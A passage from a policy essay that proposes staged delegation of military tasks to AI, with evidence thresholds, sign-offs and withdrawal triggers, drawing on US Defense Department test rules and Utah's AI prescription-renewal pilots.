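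American test rules address part of this problem. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), testers must formally validate a simulator before they use its results, focusing on how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings. The manual also calls for simulating rare and dangerous conditions. This is sensible, but these conditions have the fewest live cases to check a simulator against.

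### Four stages for one task

A commander can delegate a task in stages, so that each stage produces evidence for the next. One example is rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, which was one of the problems in the DASH 3 experiment. Missiles have cratered a runway while aircraft are in the air, and someone has to find each aircraft another airfield within reach that has a long enough runway, room to park and the right fuel.

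Testers should define what counts as a serious error before they start. Here it could mean sending an aircraft to an airfield that it can't reach with its reserve fuel or can't land on, or sending it through a friendly air defence zone whose crews don't know it is coming. The thresholds below are illustrative and do not come from any armed force's rules.

| What the system does | Evidence needed first | Who signs | What withdraws the authority |
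|---|---|---|---|
| Runs unseen beside the staff | Correct answers on stored cases | Head of the air operations centre | Nobody relies on it, so the centre can simply switch it off |
| Recommends an airfield | 300 clean cases, and results at least as good as the staff's | The service's top acquisition official for the risk, the head of the centre for the delegation | A serious error that reaches a pilot, or officers accepting too many planted errors |
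| Acts unless vetoed | 3,000 clean cases, and operators who veto planted errors in time | The executive over a group of programs for the risk, the theatre's air commander for the delegation | Diversions arriving faster than operators can check them, or a lost link |
| Acts alone within limits | 30,000 clean cases, mostly simulated, with enough live cases to check the simulator | The same executive for the risk, the theatre commander for the delegation | Any serious error, conditions outside the limits, a new software version or the end of a fixed period |

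While the staff can't see the system's choices, its errors do no harm. Evaluators compare its choices with the staff's, and where they differ, evaluators can usually tell from fuel and runway figures which was better. Bad weather closes airfields even in peacetime, so it provides many more cases than attacks do. But evaluators can't learn at this stage how officers respond to the system's advice. When it starts making recommendations, officers should therefore choose an airfield before they see its answer, and evaluators should plant some errors to see how many the officers catch.

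At the last stage, the limits might allow the system to reroute only transport aircraft, only to airfields on an approved list, and only for twelve hours. The commander should set these limits to match the tested conditions. Rerouting transport aircraft without problems is weak evidence that the system can reroute fighters, which have less spare fuel and may be carrying weapons that some airfields can't handle.

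The example adds a commander's signature, from a higher level at each of the last three stages, because the American safety grid alone would require a less senior signature as the system gained authority. The grid ranks the remaining risk and doesn't account for how much of the decision people have handed over. It treats a wrong diversion as catastrophic because one could kill an aircrew. After only 300 clean cases, such errors might still happen more than once in a thousand cases, so the risk is "high" and the service's top acquisition official must accept it. After 3,000 clean cases, the risk is "serious" and a less senior executive can accept it.

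The risk may be lower when the system only recommends, because officers still check its answers. But nobody should count on that until tests with the planted errors have shown how well officers catch mistakes.

The thresholds also take a long time to reach. If a service collects 20 independent cases a week, it needs 15 weeks for 300, almost three years for 3,000 and nearly 29 years for 30,000. It could reach the second stage, and perhaps the third, with live evidence alone, but would need a trustworthy simulator for the fourth.

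When something goes wrong, authority should normally drop back one stage. Patriot's commanders had no such steps prepared after the shootdowns of 2003.

### When the model changes

Test results, like a signed risk acceptance, apply to only one version of a system. The Department of Defense manual even requires testers to allow for the possibility that training twice on the same data will produce two different models. A team that collects 20 cases a week would have about 86 by the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for fielding a new model, enough to support a claim of "below 3.5 percent". If the supplier released a new model every three months, the team would never finish the 300 cases that each version needs before it can start making recommendations.

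Under the January 2026 strategy, the Department of War will also treat delivery within 30 days as a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. This gives suppliers a reason to replace a version when testers have only begun to learn where it fails.

A service can avoid some of the retesting by storing every past case and running the new version on all of them. Suppose the new version gives the same answer as the old one in 2,970 of 3,000 stored cases. Experts then need to check only the other 30, and if they find no serious error, the new version also has a clean record on all 3,000. This works well for rerouting, where each case has fixed facts and a single answer, but badly for a battle, where a different first move would have changed what followed.

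Replaying also fails if the developers have trained the model on the stored cases. The manual therefore requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, including unfamiliar examples as well as typical ones. After enough replays, though, developers can learn a lot about a hidden set from the scores alone, so testers have to keep adding cases.

The new version could also start at the first stage and run unseen while the old one keeps its authority. This would arguably meet the 30-day target, since the new model would be on the force's computers and working on real cases. But commanders would have to wait to benefit from a better model, and sometimes that delay will do more harm than the evidence justifies. If the new version corrects a dangerous flaw in the old one, the safest choice may be to let it make recommendations early while people check every one.

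A supplier can also change a model without telling anyone. The White House memorandum's rule against unapproved changes therefore also protects test evidence, if agencies count retraining as a material change.

### Monitoring, and people to fall back on

Conditions in the war will change even if nobody modifies the software. The Pentagon's manual calls for monitoring that detects changes in incoming data, and for a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Program managers must also decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding.

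Counting serious errors is a slow way to notice a problem. Suppose a system's error rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. At 20 cases a week, there is still a 37 percent chance of no serious error in the next five weeks. Other signs should appear sooner, such as officers overruling the system more often or a sudden run of airfields that were not in the test data. These signs don't prove that the system has become dangerous, but they are reason enough to move it back a stage and investigate.

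Returning to an earlier version works only if the service still has it. Suppliers often retire old models, so a contract should guarantee access to the tested version for as long as anyone relies on it.

Handing decisions back to people works only if they can still make them. A centre that uses AI to reroute aircraft could have its officers handle every tenth diversion by hand, and occasionally switch the system off without warning during an exercise. If the staff then took 40 minutes to reroute aircraft that had half an hour of fuel left, the commander would know that they were no longer an adequate fallback. A simpler fallback would be to give each pilot an alternate airfield before take-off.

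### American test rules and recent changes

The manual requires testers to measure whether users can predict what a system will do, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Testers must also examine how well the system withstands poisoned training data and deliberate deception. This covers much of what a commander would want to know before moving from recommendations to a veto.

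But the December 2024 edition does not apply to generative AI, which includes the language models in many new planning tools. It focuses on models trained on labelled examples, such as software that recognises vehicles. The department intended to extend it once methods for testing other kinds of model had matured. A service could therefore follow the manual for an image classifier but have no such procedure for the language model that turns the classifier's output into a plan.

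The manual covers operational testing, in which ordinary users try a system under realistic conditions. For the earlier tests that guide development, the Pentagon published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) in February 2025 and a companion on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) that September. The office responsible for these tests concedes, in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that high scores on technical tests may not reflect how a system performs in operations.

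Memorandum 11 then ordered agencies to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by 3 October 2026. They need to publish these only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see some of them. The White House also wants a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. The defence act for the 2026 budget year required a Pentagon team to write a standard framework for assessing models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more testing of targeting tools before that framework is ready.

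In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, explains that the memorandum moves testing from a civilian standards institute to the security agencies, and warns that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it". Verification will be a serious problem if Congress accepts the proposed cut to the Pentagon's operational test office. In the same piece, Horowitz sees the memorandum as more a continuation of the previous administration's policy than a change, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out.

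Allied principles are compatible with a staged approach but do not prescribe one. NATO's requirement that people be able to deactivate a misbehaving system would cover the withdrawal rules. Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers would be natural candidates to sign off at each stage.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

The US state of Utah has tried something similar in medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company, for one defined task and for a limited time. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign off. The first pilot to cover prescriptions, run by the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew doctors' prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Another company, Legion Health, does the same for some psychiatric drugs.

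Legion's agreement sets the clearest thresholds. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a doctor reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out, and agreement with the AI must exceed 98 percent. Doctors review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and agreement must exceed 99 percent. Monthly checks of a random sample follow. Legion could therefore pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6 percent. That may be acceptable, because many disagreements are harmless and the AI can't start a new drug or change a dose.

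Agreement is an awkward measure because doctors also disagree with each other. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the first doctor agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. When that doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97 percent. Slides from the State of Utah describe clinicians as agreeing with the AI about as often as with each other. If that is right, even a perfect system could not reach 98 percent agreement with a single doctor on these cases. A military test would have the same problem if experienced officers often chose different airfields, so it should check fuel and runway length instead of counting how often the system matches the staff.

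Utah handles dangerous cases separately. Certain facts, such as a pregnancy, trigger a "hard stop" that sends the patient to a human clinician. Utah's newer pilots let an AI begin a treatment. For these pilots, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires at least 95 percent agreement and no missed hard stops across hundreds of cases before doctors stop approving each prescription in advance. This is a good rule, but the total number of cases can mislead. If 5 percent of 500 patients should trigger a hard stop, only 25 cases test whether the system catches them. Even if it missed none of those, its true miss rate could still be about 11 percent. For rerouting, the equivalent is to count the cases that involved a closed runway or an aircraft short of fuel.

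The office also changed its rules as it learned. Doctronic's AI could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs its own 250. The office moves a pilot forward based on evidence instead of a timetable. Doctronic was still in the first phase after seven months, whereas the Pentagon allows 30 days for a new model.

The first phase helped keep the pilot going through an early dispute. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it began, called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. A commander could answer similar objections the same way while a system was running unseen.

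Responsibility is clearer than in most military cases. A licensed doctor's name is on every prescription, patients can still sue, and the company must carry insurance or set money aside. In the newer pilots, a severe event must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours, and the AI immediately loses its independence and doctors go back to reviewing everything. The state can end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

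The precedent has limits. After about three months of Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit, and the early figures came from the company's own doctors. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses. The office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but a military system would face enemies looking for such weaknesses.

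### Proof in wartime

Critics can fairly object that armed forces at war have no time for 3,000 clean trials. The enemy might destroy the bases before a service had proved its rerouting tool. People also make mistakes, especially after a missile has hit their headquarters. If the surviving staff would get 10 percent of diversions badly wrong, a commander has good reason to use a system with 100 clean trials, because its error rate is probably below 3 percent.

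Mistakes that people can correct also need less proof. Utah's office applies a similar rule, demanding more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. Suppose controllers correct 95 percent of wrong diversions before fuel runs low. An error rate below 1 percent then leads to harm in fewer than 1 in 2,000 cases. For an action that nobody could undo, testers would need 6,000 clean trials to support that figure. Here they need 300, plus about 60 planted errors that controllers correct every time. (Combining two estimates lowers the overall confidence somewhat, to at least 90 percent.)

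A diversion becomes harder to correct as the aircraft burns fuel, so a commander could let the system act alone only while an aircraft has, say, 40 minutes of spare fuel. With less than that, a person would decide, or the pilot would go to the alternate airfield chosen before take-off. The commander could also make a wartime grant expire after a day, so someone would have to review the results and sign again.

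War produces evidence quickly for some tasks. A busy air force might reroute hundreds of aircraft in a week and know within an hour whether each had landed safely. But a strike on the wrong target can go unnoticed for years. So even if a fast campaign gives a targeting system and a rerouting system the same number of cases without a known error, that doesn't justify delegating target selection on the same terms as rerouting.

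The objection is strongest for missile defence, where a mistake is irreversible and waiting for a person may also be fatal. An official may have to accept a much higher risk there, for a short time and in a small area. Services can reduce that risk by starting early and running the system unseen beside a crew during years of peacetime exercises. They would then have a record, before any war, of how often it would have fired at a friendly aircraft.
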